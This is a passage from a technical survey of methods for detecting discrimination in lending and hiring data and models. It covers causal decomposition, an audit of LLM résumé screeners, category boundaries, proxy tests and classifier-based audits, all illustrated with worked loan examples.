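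They applied the method to COMPAS, using the tool's risk score as the outcome and counting a score above 5 as high. For race, the spurious effect was between 0.235 and 0.277, meaning African-American defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely to get a high score. For age, the direct effect of being over 30 was between −0.235 and 0.001, so it probably lowered the chance of a high score but may have had no effect. For sex, the indirect effect of being male was between −0.058 and 0.174, so it could have either raised or lowered that chance.

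The narrow range for race is the least informative result, despite its apparent precision, because the graph contained no causal path from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects were therefore zero regardless of the data, and the whole observed difference of 0.254 had to be spurious. In Binkytė and colleagues' graphs for the same defendants, race affected the number of prior offences, which would have given at least part of the difference a causal path. Rho and colleagues argue that a spurious effect on an algorithm's output should still count as unfair when its sources are not fully known. Their ranges allow for uncertainty about hidden causes within a graph, but they used only one graph for each attribute.

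### An audit of AI résumé screeners

Researchers who create their own data know how its features arose. Yu, Park and Moon (2026) used this advantage in *PopResume* to test AI models that score job applicants. They generated 60,884 artificial résumés for nurses, teachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers, using US population surveys to keep gender, race, age, education, experience and place of residence related as they are among real workers. Earlier audits had usually broken these relationships by swapping names on otherwise identical résumés.

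Yu and colleagues split the mediators in Plečko and Bareinboim's model into two sets. Education and years of experience form the business necessity path, while name and home state form the redlining path. Since the two sets may affect each other, the size of each effect depends on which set the analyst changes first, so Yu and colleagues average the results from the two orders. For the bank that approves only high-income northerners, averaging would divide the leftover 0.12 equally, giving 0.30 to neighbourhood and 0.10 to income.

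Researchers asked four language models working on text and four models that can read images, all released by 2025, to score résumés from 0 to 100. Combining five jobs, three formats, two protected attributes and four models per format gave 120 cases.

| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, though the résumé did not state gender or race | 49 of 80 |
| Both business necessity and redlining effects | 53 of 120 |
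| Business necessity effect only | 6 of 120 |
| Redlining effect only | 6 of 120 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancelled out | 6 of 120 |

Mistral 7B scored male and female construction labourers almost equally, with a total difference of 0.24 points that could be due to chance. The estimated direct effect was 2.43 points in favour of women and the estimated indirect effect was 2.67 points in favour of men, so the two nearly cancelled out. A test of outcomes alone would have found no evidence of discrimination. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

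The results for accountants raise doubts about the division itself. Positive figures favour men.

| Model | Total | Direct | Education and experience | Name and state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (text) | 1.08 | 5.25 | 2.03 | −6.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 3.37 | 2.02 | −3.05 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.18 | 2.22 | 1.59 | −2.63 |

Yu and colleagues suggest that the direct effects arise because the models infer gender from names or education and then use it. But by their own definition, an effect that passes through a name is part of the redlining path. In a text résumé, gender can influence the model only through the name, state, education and experience, so the direct effect should be zero.

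The estimation is the more likely source of the large direct and redlining effects of opposite sign. To make the calculation stable, Yu and colleagues sorted first names into male-typical, female-typical and neutral, and any information lost in the sorting can reappear as a direct effect. The method also has to estimate how a model would score men with women's names, and the data contain few such men. If the program could not reliably tell the two effects apart, one would expect this pattern, though the totals would not be affected. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the method on a model with a known, deliberately added bias.

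### Can sex or race be a cause?

All these methods treat group membership as something that could have been different while the rest of the world stayed the same. An older objection, associated with the statistician Paul Holland, is that race and sex can't be causes because nobody can assign them to people in an experiment. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann make a deeper objection in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). An arrow from sex to another feature implies that the two are separate and that sex produces the feature, but they argue that many such features are part of what sex is as a social category. If a society regards certain subjects as women's subjects, that expectation helps make "woman" the category it is there, so no intervention could change a person's sex while leaving the expectation untouched.

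In the loan example, this argument implies that living in a poorer, segregated part of the city may be part of what it means to belong to group B. If so, imagining a member of B with the neighbourhood of an A, as the graph requires, changes the kind of person being considered and not only one detail. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart similarly argue that statements about what would have happened to someone had they been of another race often have no clear truth value, because the people making them have not said what they take race to be.

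Pearl argues that a cause need not be something people can manipulate. The Moon causes tides, although nobody can move it. This argument is a better reply to Holland than to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who object that sex cannot be separated from its supposed effects, whether or not anyone can change it.

A more practical reply is to consider a change in what the decision-maker believes about a person's race, rather than a change in the race itself. James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed this in 2011, and experimenters do it whenever they send employers identical résumés under different names. Zhang and colleagues similarly describe the direct effect as the change in decisions if the decision-makers "are told that these individuals were from the other group". This approach works well for direct discrimination but does not cover indirect discrimination, where the decision-maker may have no belief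 about a person's group.

For indirect effects, the analyst can intervene on the mediator instead. In the loan example, 0.18 is then the amount by which B's approval rate would rise if its members lived in the North as often as members of A do, with their incomes unchanged. Nobody's group has to change, and a city could in principle make this happen. But the question is now more specific, because moving people north is a different intervention from building better housing in the South or ordering the bank to ignore addresses. Ordering the bank to ignore addresses would remove the neighbourhood effect, but it would raise B's approval rate to 0.56 only if the bank also decided to treat every applicant as favourably as it now treats A's mix of northerners and southerners.

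## How sorting numeric features into categories changes the result

In the loan example, every applicant has either a high or a low income. Real loan records contain exact incomes, ages and amounts, which many detection methods cannot use until the analyst sorts them into categories, a step called discretisation. The number of categories and the position of their boundaries can each make a disparity appear or disappear.

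### Why the methods need categories

A chi-square table with a separate row for every exact income would have only one person in most rows, and the test is unreliable when expected counts are so small. In rule mining, a condition such as "income = 41,250" would fit almost nobody, so no rule containing it could reach the minimum support. Ruggieri and colleagues sorted continuous features into ranges and left using them directly to future work.

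A causal graph can contain numeric features, but the calculations in the previous section require an approval rate for every combination of the features that affect the decision. Five features have 32 combinations if each has two categories, and 100,000 if each has ten, which is about twice the number of people in the Adult dataset. Zhang and colleagues reduced each feature in Adult to two categories, which keeps the number of combinations small but discards most of the detail in a feature such as age. Some causal methods avoid categories by fitting equations to the numbers. LiNGAM, for example, does this but assumes that every relationship is linear.

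### Three ways to cut

Equal-width categories divide a feature's range into intervals of equal length, while equal-count categories, or quantiles, each contain the same number of people. The two methods differ most for features with a few extreme values. If nine applicants earn between 20,000 and 60,000 dollars and the tenth earns a million, two equal-width categories put the tenth applicant alone in one category and the other nine in the other, while two equal-count categories contain five people each.

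An analyst can also choose cuts that predict the outcome. Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this on the German credit data in *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation*. Their program chooses boundaries that make the credit ratings within each category as uniform as possible, with a penalty for very small categories. Such cuts preserve more of a feature's information about the decision. But testing the same decisions against these categories will overstate the association, because the program picked the boundaries that make it look strong.

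The main studies of discrimination mostly divided numeric features into categories with equal numbers of records. Ruggieri and colleagues did so for the 1999 bank loans. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning*, which covers 103,481 applications from the Chicago area, divided income and loan amount into five equal-count categories each. Criado and colleagues report using quantiles for all numeric features, but the age bands in their list of exceptions begin with 0 to 16. That band would be empty in both of their datasets, so it cannot be a quantile.

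Ruggieri and colleagues cut age in the German credit data at 30.2, 41.4 and 52.6, which are 11.2 years apart, but did not name their method. They probably divided the age range into five equal bands and merged the two oldest. *FETA* (2022), a study of fairness in neural networks, gives the age range in the data as 19 to 75, so five equal bands would each be 11.2 years wide.

In that study, the cutoff also determined who belonged to a protected group, since "older people" meant those over 52.6. A single 80-year-old applicant would have raised the boundary to 55.6 under the same calculation. Some of the most extreme rules about older people are based on two or three applicants, so a three-year shift could eliminate those rules.

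Some researchers choose the boundaries of protected groups based on the disparities between the resulting groups. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) does this for skin colour, measured on a continuous scale, instead of using predefined skin types. This can reveal a disadvantaged group that the usual types split up. However, the groups need checking on fresh data, because a search for the boundaries with the largest disparity will find some disparity by chance.

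### A pocket of group B

Suppose 900 applicants live within 30 km of a bank's branch, 30 in each kilometre. Group B makes up 10% of applicants everywhere except between 9 and 11 km, where it makes up 90%. An analyst wants to know whether distance is a proxy for group membership.

| Categories | Highest share of B in any category | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km wide | 18% | 9.9 |
| 2 km wide, starting at 0 km | 50% | 128 |
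| 2 km wide, shifted by 1 km | 90% | 276 |

The 10 km categories hide the pocket because the boundary at 10 km cuts it in half and mixes each half with 270 people who mostly belong to A. In the 2 km categories that start at zero, the same boundary splits the pocket between 8–10 km and 10–12 km. Only the shifted categories include one that matches the pocket. Categories with equal numbers of applicants would not have helped, because these applicants are evenly spread and the boundaries would be the same as with equal widths.

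The chi-square test finds a significant association at the 5% level in all three cases. But an analyst using the 10 km categories would conclude that B is slightly more common within 20 km of the branch, and would have no reason to suspect a policy that affected people living 9 to 11 km away.

Narrower categories are more likely to isolate the pocket, but they also produce false pockets. Categories 100 metres wide would each contain three people. If everyone outside the pocket had a 10% chance of belonging to B, about eight of the 280 categories there would have a majority from B by luck. With one person per category, the highest share of B is always 100%.

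### Sharma's test for the most revealing category

Weerts and colleagues warned that mutual information can miss a proxy that works for only part of a group. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a "distributional proxy test" based only on the most revealing part of a feature. The program sorts numeric features into categories by quantile, calculates the protected group's share of the people in each category, and flags the feature if the highest share reaches a threshold.

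A single threshold for all groups would make proxies for rare groups much harder to detect. If half of all applicants belong to a group, a category in which 95% do has raised the odds of membership by a factor of 19. If only 3% belong to the group, a category would have to raise the odds by a factor of about 614 to reach 95%. Sharma therefore fixes this factor, known as the Bayes factor, and uses Bayes' rule to work out the threshold for each group:

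T = Fp / (1 − p + Fp)

Here F is the required Bayes factor and p is the group's share of all applicants. With F set to 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half of the applicants and 37% for one that makes up 3%.

In the distance example, B is 15.3% of all applicants, so the threshold is 77%. The test would flag distance with the shifted categories and miss it with the other two. Sharma acknowledges that a boundary can split a pocket, and suggests sliding a window along the feature instead. A window of 60 people would find the pocket wherever it was. But in this example the window would take 841 overlapping positions, and each could produce a false alarm.

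Sharma compared the method with mutual information and other measures on 10,000 artificial records in which 20% of people belonged to the protected group. The table shows three features that each multiply the odds of membership by 100 at their most revealing point. The threshold was 0.826.

| How the feature reveals the group | Sharma's measure | Mutual information | Correlation | Distance correlation |
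|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group rises steadily | 0.95 | 0.315 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Pocket containing a tenth of people | 0.91 | 0.147 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Rare value held by 1% of people | 0.92 | 0.014 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Distance correlation can detect relationships of any shape, but like the other standard measures, it is much lower for the pocket and the rare value than for the steady rise. Sharma's measure is about the same for all three.

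However, this experiment was easier than a real search because Sharma placed the pocket exactly in the fifth tenth of the data, and the test used tenths as its categories. If the pocket had straddled a boundary, the two categories it fell in would each have had about 54% from the group, and the test would have missed it.

On the Adult dataset, Sharma required a Bayes factor of 19 and examined each value of each feature separately.

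| Group | Value | People with the value | Share in the group | Threshold | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Wife | 2,331 | 99.9% | 90.4% | 0.055 |
| Women | Works in a private household | 242 | 94.2% | 90.4% | 0.004 |
| Black | Born in Haiti | 75 | 96.0% | 66.8% | 0.003 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | Born in China | 122 | 97.5% | 37.9% | 0.008 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | Born in the United States | 43,832 | 1.0% | 37.9% | 0.035 |
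| Other race | Born in the Dominican Republic | 103 | 20.4% | 13.7% | 0.001 |

The test flagged every value in this table except birth in the United States. Mutual information is higher for birth in the United States than for birth in China, because people born in the United States are very unlikely to be Asian or Pacific Islander and make up most of the dataset. That ranking would mislead a lender looking for values that single out members of the group. But the Bayes threshold has a drawback too, since it flags birth in the Dominican Republic even though four out of five people born there do not belong to the group that the value supposedly reveals.

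To allow for chance, Sharma compares the threshold with the lower end of a confidence interval and leaves out values held by fewer than 30 people. This minimum excludes Laos, which Weerts and colleagues used to warn about small numbers. But the program calculates each interval separately, so it does not correct for picking the highest of many shares, and Sharma advises users to guard against this themselves.

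Lenders often have to estimate applicants' race from their surnames and addresses, and this makes proxies look weaker. Suppose the estimate gives every member of a group a 90% chance of belonging to it and everyone else 10%. A category in which 95% of applicants are members would then appear to have 86%. Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate, but this does not work for a feature such as postcode if the estimate uses people's addresses.

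The paper also describes a way to alter a flagged feature so that it reveals less about group membership. In 2018 Californian census data, Sharma flagged education as a proxy for people recorded as "some other race", using a much weaker required factor of 3. Removing education reduced a program's accuracy at ranking people by income from 0.896 to 0.887, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing. One version of the altered feature kept 77% of the benefit of including education and reduced the group's highest share of any category from 29% to 16%.

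The chosen factor determines what a lender has to investigate. In the loan example, 80% of applicants from the South belong to B, so living there raises the odds of membership by a factor of 4. The test would flag neighbourhood if the required factor were 3 but not if it were 19, even though neighbourhood accounts for 18 of the 24 points in the outcome gap. Sharma leaves the choice of factor to the organisation running the test. Sharma works for Upstart, a consumer lending platform, which funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods. The paper presents the test as a way to detect direct discrimination and does not examine lending decisions.

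### Gaps that coarse categories create

Categories that are too wide can also make a fair rule look discriminatory. Suppose a bank decides by income alone, which is a justified feature.

| Income | Approval rate | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| 40,000 | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 60,000 | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| 80,000 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

The bank approves 60% of A and 40% of B, and income explains the whole gap. But if an analyst sorts applicants into those earning less than 50,000 and those earning more, the approval rates are 33% for A and 29% for B in the lower category, and 71% and 67% in the upper one. About five points of the gap now appear unexplained, because members of A still earn more than members of B within each category.

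To compare similar applicants, the researchers in the Chicago mortgage study used a program that sorted them into five clusters by income, loan amount, debt relative to income, and loan relative to property value. In one cluster, lenders refused 44.8% of Black applicants and 20.3% of white applicants. The researchers conclude that these four features cannot explain the gap. But five clusters for almost 100,000 applications are very broad, so Black and white applicants in the same cluster could still differ in all four features. The records also lack credit scores, which matter a great deal to lenders.

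### Studies that moved the boundaries

Asudeh and colleagues measured how the choice of category boundaries affects decisions made by programs trained on the data. They call a set of categories biased if a group's share of any category differs from its share of the whole dataset. When they divided age in the German credit data into six categories with equal numbers of people, the largest difference for women was 25 percentage points, compared with about 10 for credit amount and loan length. They then moved the boundaries to reduce these differences and retrained the programs each time.

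| Largest differences allowed | Outcome ratio | Outcome gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original categories | 0.938 | 0.055 | 67% |
| 80% of the original | 0.980 | 0.018 | 70% |
| 60% of the original | 0.983 | 0.015 | 70% |
| About 50% of the original | 0.995 | 0.005 | 70% |

These figures are for logistic regression. Depending on the categories, an analyst could report a gap of five points or almost none from the same 1,000 people. But the figures are weak evidence that better categories make lending fairer. A program that called every applicant a good risk would also be right 70% of the time, because 700 of the 1,000 are good risks. Asudeh and colleagues also report that the F1 score, which measures how well a program identifies one class, fell from 0.25 to 0.18. If 30% of the test applicants were bad risks, these scores imply that the program labelled about 14% as bad risks at first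 and only 7% at the end. The gap may have shrunk largely because the program was refusing so few applicants.

The Chicago study applied the same technique to rule mining. In the original income categories, the largest difference between a racial group's share of a category and its share of all applicants was 9.6 percentage points. With seven racial groups, the program could not find boundaries that kept this difference below 5 points. It found boundaries that kept it below 8, but the number of applicants in each category then differed from an equal split by 29% on average.

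Moving the category boundaries increased the number of rules from 2,214 to 2,454 but left the three rules that predicted refusal unchanged. All three involved high debt relative to income, a feature whose categories the researchers had not moved. No rule included race, because a rule had to cover at least 10% of all applications and refused Black applicants made up only about 6%. The study therefore could not show whether the boundaries affect rules about racial discrimination.

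Balanced categories suit organisations that want to publish data or train a program, but are a poor choice for detecting proxies. If every income category contained the same share of group B, a chi-square test would show no association between income and group, however much the two groups' earnings differed.

A safer approach is to try many reasonable categories and report all the results. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, call this a multiverse analysis. In a study of public health insurance, they used four versions of age: exact years, ten-year bands, three quantiles and four quantiles. They treated income similarly, using 10,000-dollar bands. These options and seven other design choices produced 61,440 versions of the analysis, which let them estimate how much each choice affected the measured disparity. Reporting the whole range also makes it harder for a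 company to publish only the most flattering version.

### Moving the line between outcomes

Researchers often sort the outcome into categories too, as in the Adult dataset, which splits income at 50,000 dollars. Such a line can matter a lot. Suppose men's incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100,000 dollars, and women's between 0 and 70,000.

| Income line | Men above it | Women above it | Outcome gap | Outcome ratio |
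|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 93% | 90% | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 35,000 | 65% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 63,000 | 37% | 10% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 84,000 | 16% | 0% | 0.16 | 0 |

The incomes are the same in every row, but the outcome ratio passes the four-fifths rule with a cutoff of 7,000 dollars and is zero with a cutoff of 84,000. The gap is almost the same at the 35,000 and 84,000 dollar cutoffs, although half of all women are above the first and none are above the second.

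*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) showed that the Adult dataset's income threshold of 50,000 dollars is unusually high. In 1994 the median income was 26,000 dollars, and 76% of people earned less than 50,000, as did 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A classifier that predicted "below 50,000" for every woman would therefore be right about nine times out of ten. This helps explain why a standard classifier was more accurate for women (92.7%) and Black people (91.4%) than overall (85%), even though classifiers often work less well for disadvantaged groups.

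To test other income cutoffs, Ding and colleagues traced the dataset back to the original survey and rebuilt it with exact incomes for 49,531 people. They trained programs to predict whether someone earned more than a cutoff, which ranged from 6,000 to 70,000 dollars. Changing the cutoff substantially changed the gap between groups in the share of people predicted to earn more than it, as well as the gap in the share of actual higher earners whom the program identified. *FETA* concludes from their results that unfairness is worst near 30,000 dollars. Removing the disparities also reduced accuracy much more near 25,000 dollars than near 50,000. At the highest cutoffs, so few people earned more than the cutoff that some comparisons were too uncertain to be useful.

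These experiments measured predictions, but the same problem affects studies of the records themselves. Zhang and colleagues found an indirect effect of 0.175, through marital status, on women's chance of earning more than 50,000 dollars. The effect could be quite different for another amount, which researchers can now check with the rebuilt data. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025), a study of how anonymising data affects fairness, uses the median income as its default threshold and then repeats the analysis with others.

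### Methods that use exact values

In 2011, Binh Thanh Luong, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini proposed comparing each person with their nearest neighbours in the data. Ruggieri and Turini's later procedure begins with the same comparison. The idea comes from situation testing, in which investigators send similar applicants from different groups to the same employer or landlord. For an applicant from group B whom a bank refused, the program finds the k most similar members of each group. If k is eight and the bank refused six of the neighbours from B and two of those from A, the difference in refusal rates is 0.5.

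This avoids fixed boundaries, but the analyst has to choose k, which works much like the width of a category. A small k makes the result depend on a few people, and a large one brings in people who are not very similar. In the distance example, only six members of A live between 9 and 11 km from the branch, so a search for 16 neighbours from A would have to take ten from outside the pocket. The analyst must also decide how to combine features, for instance how many years of age count as much as 10,000 dollars of income, and this choice affects who the neighbours are.

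Maximal correlation, another measure of how strongly two numeric variables depend on each other, is the highest correlation that any transformation of the two variables can produce. In the distance example, the ordinary correlation between distance and membership of B is only −0.09, because the pocket is a small departure from an otherwise flat pattern. Replacing each distance with 1 inside the pocket and 0 outside it raises the correlation to 0.55, the maximum for the underlying pattern.

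The right transformation is hard to find from limited data. If all 900 applicants lived at slightly different distances, a program free to choose any transformation could give each distance its own value and reach a correlation of 1, just as one-person categories always contain a share of 100%. Analysts therefore have to restrict which transformations the program can use. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that maximal correlation is difficult to compute and that there is no known way to estimate it accurately for continuous protected attributes. Distance correlation is simpler to calculate, but it gave a weak result for the pocket in Sharma's experiment.

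Regression can also use exact values if the analyst specifies the shape of the relationship. A straight line fitted to the distance example would predict that B makes up 17% of applicants at 10 km, when the true figure is 90%. A flexible curve could come much closer, but the analyst would have to decide how sharply it can bend. A curve that bends too little would smooth out the pocket, and one that bends too much would fit chance clusters elsewhere.

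## Detection that depends on a trained classifier

A classifier is a program that learns from past records to predict a category for new cases, such as "approve" or "refuse". Many classifiers accept exact ages and incomes and can combine dozens of features, so analysts do not have to divide values into ranges or list combinations of features in advance. Analysts can train a classifier to predict the protected attribute from the other features, which shows whether the data contain proxies for it. They can also train one to predict the decision and then experiment on it, for example by changing an applicant's address and checking whether the prediction changes. In both cases, a different classifier may give a different result.

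### Predicting the group

Feldman and colleagues reason that if nobody can predict applicants' groups from the features in a dataset, no decision based on those features can treat the groups very differently. They measure predictability by the balanced error rate, the average of a classifier's error rates for the two groups. Ordinary accuracy would mislead when one group is much larger, because a classifier could score well by always predicting that group, even though its balanced error rate would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

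In the loan example, the best guess is A for everyone in the North and B for everyone in the South. This is wrong for 20% of each group, so the balanced error rate is 0.2. Adding income does not change any of the guesses.

A short argument connects this rate to the four-fifths rule. Take any lending rule and treat its decisions as guesses about group, with "approved" meaning A and "refused" meaning B. If the rule approves a share a of group A and a share b of group B, the guesses are wrong for 1 − a of A and b of B:

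balanced error rate = (1 − a + b) / 2

If b is no more than four-fifths of a, then a is at least 1.25b, and the balanced error rate is at most

1/2 − b/8

So if even the best possible classifier has a balanced error rate above this limit, no rule that approves at least a share b of the protected group can have an outcome ratio of 0.8 or less. Feldman and colleagues then certify the data as free of disparate impact. In the loan example, b is 0.38 and the limit is 0.45, so a balanced error rate of 0.2 is much too low to certify the data. A bank could use these data to lend to everyone in the North and nobody in the South, approving 80% of A and 20% of B.

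The test therefore assesses what a lender could do with the data, not what this bank did. If the bank had lent by income alone, it would have passed the four-fifths rule, but its records would still have failed certification because they list neighbourhoods.

A certificate offers little protection when few people succeed. If a lender approved 4% of group A and 2% of group B, the outcome ratio would be 0.5, but guessing people's group from its decisions would be little better than chance, with a balanced error rate of 0.49. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) warns that a high balanced error rate does not by itself rule out disparate impact. Feldman and colleagues point out that a company could exploit this by interviewing many people from the protected group and hiring few of them, which lowers b. Comparing hiring rates directly would reveal the disparity.

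The guarantee also depends on having the best possible classifier. Suppose everyone in A either owns a house or rents a flat, everyone in B either rents a house or owns a flat, and the four types are equally common. Neither the type of home nor whether it is owned predicts a person's group on its own, but together they identify it exactly. Logistic regression normally gives each feature its own weight and adds the results, so it would do no better than guessing. A test using it would certify the data, even though a bank could approve all of A and none of B by lending only to house owners and flat renters. A decision tree that split people by one feature and then the other would identify everyone's group correctly.

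Feldman and colleagues accept that a better classifier makes a more sensitive detector, but all three kinds of classifier in their experiments would have failed on this example. They tried the test on Adult, the German credit data and the results of 118 firefighters from the *Ricci* case, altering the features by varying amounts to make the group harder to predict. Nearly every version that passed the test also gave an outcome ratio above 0.8 when the classifiers predicted the decision. However, they had removed all features with unordered categories, which in Adult would exclude the relationship feature, the strongest proxy for sex.

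The alteration gives both groups the same distribution of each feature but keeps people's ranks within their own group. On Adult, balanced accuracy in predicting income fell only from about 74% to 72%. On the German data, accuracy fell from about 72% to 50%, no better than chance. The method makes no exception for justified features, so in the loan example it would remove group differences in income as thoroughly as those in neighbourhood.

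### Swapping features

An analyst can test a model that predicts decisions by changing one feature, keeping the rest fixed and checking whether the prediction changes. Changing only the protected attribute can reveal direct discrimination, but it misses any effect the attribute has through other features.

In *Detection and Evaluation of bias-inducing Features in Machine learning*, Openja, Laberge and Khomh (2023) compare swapping one feature alone with also swapping features that come later in a causal order. The analyst may specify only part of this order. On the COMPAS reoffending data, swapping race alone affected the predictions less than swapping any other feature alone. When they also swapped sex, age, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, race had roughly as large an effect as sex, though age still had the largest.

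This increase is partly a result of the method. The program pairs each feature with every later one and adds up the effects, so features early in the order have more effects added to their totals. Race came first and had four pairs, which contributed 0.07, 0.23, 0.17 and 0.11 by one measure. The charge came last and had none, so it dropped to the bottom even though its effect in the single swaps was among the largest. The program also flips the later feature to its opposite category, however weak the link between the two features. If 52% of group B and 50% of group A wanted large loans, it would reverse everyone's loan size and count the result towards the effect of group.

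*FlipTest* (2019) avoids such exaggerated changes by matching people in one group with realistic counterparts in the other. It uses optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with as little change as possible. In the loan example, matching B to A would require changing 300 neighbourhoods and 100 incomes. The analyst then looks at the people whose predictions differ from their counterparts' and at the features that changed most. This comparison does not show that group membership causes the differences, because the matching is based on statistical patterns without a causal graph.

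Whatever the method of swapping, comparing each person's predictions before and after the swap is safer than comparing overall approval rates. If a model approved every man and no women, swapping the sex of everyone in an evenly divided pool would reverse every decision but leave the overall approval rate at 50%.

### Why a model's gap differs from the gap in the records

A classifier trained on the loan example would learn that the bank approves 80% of high-income northerners, 20% of low-income southerners and 50% of each of the other two groups. To make decisions, it must turn these rates into yes or no. If it approves only applicants whose rate is above 50%, only high-income northerners get loans. If it also approves those at exactly 50%, everyone except low-income southerners gets one. If the classifier learned from a sample of the records, sampling error could also put its estimate for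 one of the 50% groups slightly above 50% and the other slightly below.

| Whom the model approves | Approved in A | Approved in B | Outcome gap | Outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income northerners only | 48% | 8% | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Everyone except low-income southerners | 92% | 52% | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Everyone in the North | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Everyone with a high income | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.67 |
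| The bank's actual decisions | 62% | 38% | 0.24 | 0.61 |

All four models match the bank's decisions 66.8% of the time, so they can't be ranked by accuracy. The model that approves everyone with a high income ignores neighbourhood. An analyst who tested only that model would find no redlining and might wrongly clear the bank, whose staff do use neighbourhood. Comparing the average predicted chance in each group would avoid the problem of the cutoff and recover the bank's rates of 62% and 38%.

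With real data too, the gap between groups in a model's predictions can be larger or smaller than the gap in the data. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, trained three kinds of model on several public datasets. In their version of COMPAS, the share of people who did not reoffend was 13 percentage points higher among white defendants than among African-American ones, but the gap in the models' predictions was 21 to 26 points. In the German credit data, 73% of people over 25 were good risks, against 58% of younger applicants. The models' predictions reduced this 15-point gap to an average of 6 to 9 points. The German results are less reliable because they varied by about 10 points between repetitions, each of which tested only about 100 applicants.

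Retraining the same type of model can also change the result. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) found that the order in which a neural network receives its training records has a dominant influence on how fair its predictions are to different groups. The most recent records affect fairness immediately, and predictions for under-represented groups are the least certain. The study also showed that developers can choose the order to get the accuracy they want for each group, so a company could choose an order that improves its audit results.

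An analyst can measure this kind of arbitrariness for each person. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) collects models with similar accuracy and similar error gaps, and calculates the probability that two picked at random would make the same prediction for a given defendant. In the loan example, two of the four models would approve the 440 applicants in the middle rows and two would refuse them, so two models picked independently would give these applicants the same decision half the time.

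Even after training, a model can give different results on different computers. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) tested a language model with 24 billion parameters that classified Californians as employed or not. Storing its numbers in an eight-bit format raised the share of people it selected from 45% to 54% and reduced the gap between men and women from 0.057 to 0.042, so it passed an audit that allowed a gap of up to 0.05. When Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, both failed. Changing only the precision of the arithmetic, however, altered some individual decisions but no audit results in the main tests. At the original cutoffs, every reversal of an audit result involved a gap so close to the limit that sampling error could explain which side it fell on.

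### When the model is what matters

These objections no longer hold if the model itself makes the decisions. If the bank replaced its staff with the strictest model in the table, it would approve 8% of B instead of 38%. An audit of the old records would miss this change because it would still show a gap of 24 points. For people applying after the change, the model's decisions are the relevant evidence.

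Flexible models can also use patterns that simpler tests do not detect. In the housing example, the correlation and the mutual information between group and each feature are zero, but a decision tree could find the combination of features that identifies group B and use it to refuse everyone in that group. As Sharma notes, a sufficiently complex model can also single out one revealing value of a feature. An analyst auditing such a model should search for proxies with a classifier at least as flexible. The analyst must test this classifier on records it was not trained on, because a flexible classifier can memorise individual applicants and appear to find proxies that do not exist.

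### What a family of models can learn

Companies often want to know the risk before they have chosen a model. Vasquez, Domeniconi and Rangwala (2025), in *DispaRisk*, estimate how much models of a particular design, called a family, can learn about each group from a dataset. They train one model from the family on 80% of the records and note the probability p that it gives to the correct answer for each remaining person. They convert this into uncertainty:

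uncertainty = −log₂ p

A probability of 0.5 gives one bit of uncertainty, and 0.8 gives 0.32 bits. DispaRisk is the average uncertainty for the advantaged group minus the average for the disadvantaged group. A negative value means that the family's uncertainty is higher for disadvantaged people, so it may make more mistakes about them.

Vasquez and colleagues tried four families of models on each of three datasets: 299,285 income records from US surveys, 50,000 images of people labelled by occupation, and 24,802 tweets labelled for harassment. They then trained two models from each family, one simple and one complex, and checked whether DispaRisk had predicted their disparities. Tweets in African-American dialect were labelled "no harassment" 25 percentage points less often than other tweets, and the DeBERTa family of language models was among the most likely to widen that gap.

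Among the image models, the MobileNet family had the largest gap between men and others in how often it predicted the occupation "lawman". A family's ranking can depend on the measure. For "nurse", MobileNet came closest of the four families to equal prediction rates but had the largest gap in recognising actual nurses.

The evidence that DispaRisk predicts disparities is weak because it covers only four model families per dataset. The paper also contradicts itself about the income data. It describes the linear models as the least likely to amplify bias and the GELU family, which uses a curved activation function, as the most likely, but elsewhere it says that GELU reduces the disparity most.

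In the loan example, DispaRisk would find no risk. A model that had learned the bank's rates would have an average uncertainty of 0.84 bits for both groups, because A has many applicants who are almost certain to be approved and B has just as many who are almost certain to be refused. Yet of the applicants the bank had approved, the strictest model in the table would approve 62% in A and only 17% in B. Vasquez and colleagues also use a version that counts only people with the favourable outcome. It would detect the problem, because the average uncertainty would be 0.61 bits for A and 1.22 bits for B.

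In *Uncovering Fairness through Data Complexity as an Early Indicator*, Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025) use 73 artificial datasets and 30 real ones to measure whether one group's outcomes are harder to classify than the other's, for example because favourable and unfavourable cases overlap more. They mine rules that link these differences to the fairness of three kinds of classifier. They report consistent links for some of their measures, and these measures could serve as early warnings of unfairness.

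### Proxies, wrong labels and missing people

Ceccon and colleagues damaged datasets to find out which faults lead to discrimination. They removed part or all of the disadvantaged group from the training records, or changed some of its favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones. They trained models without the protected attribute as an input, tested them on records without the added damage, and repeated each experiment ten times.

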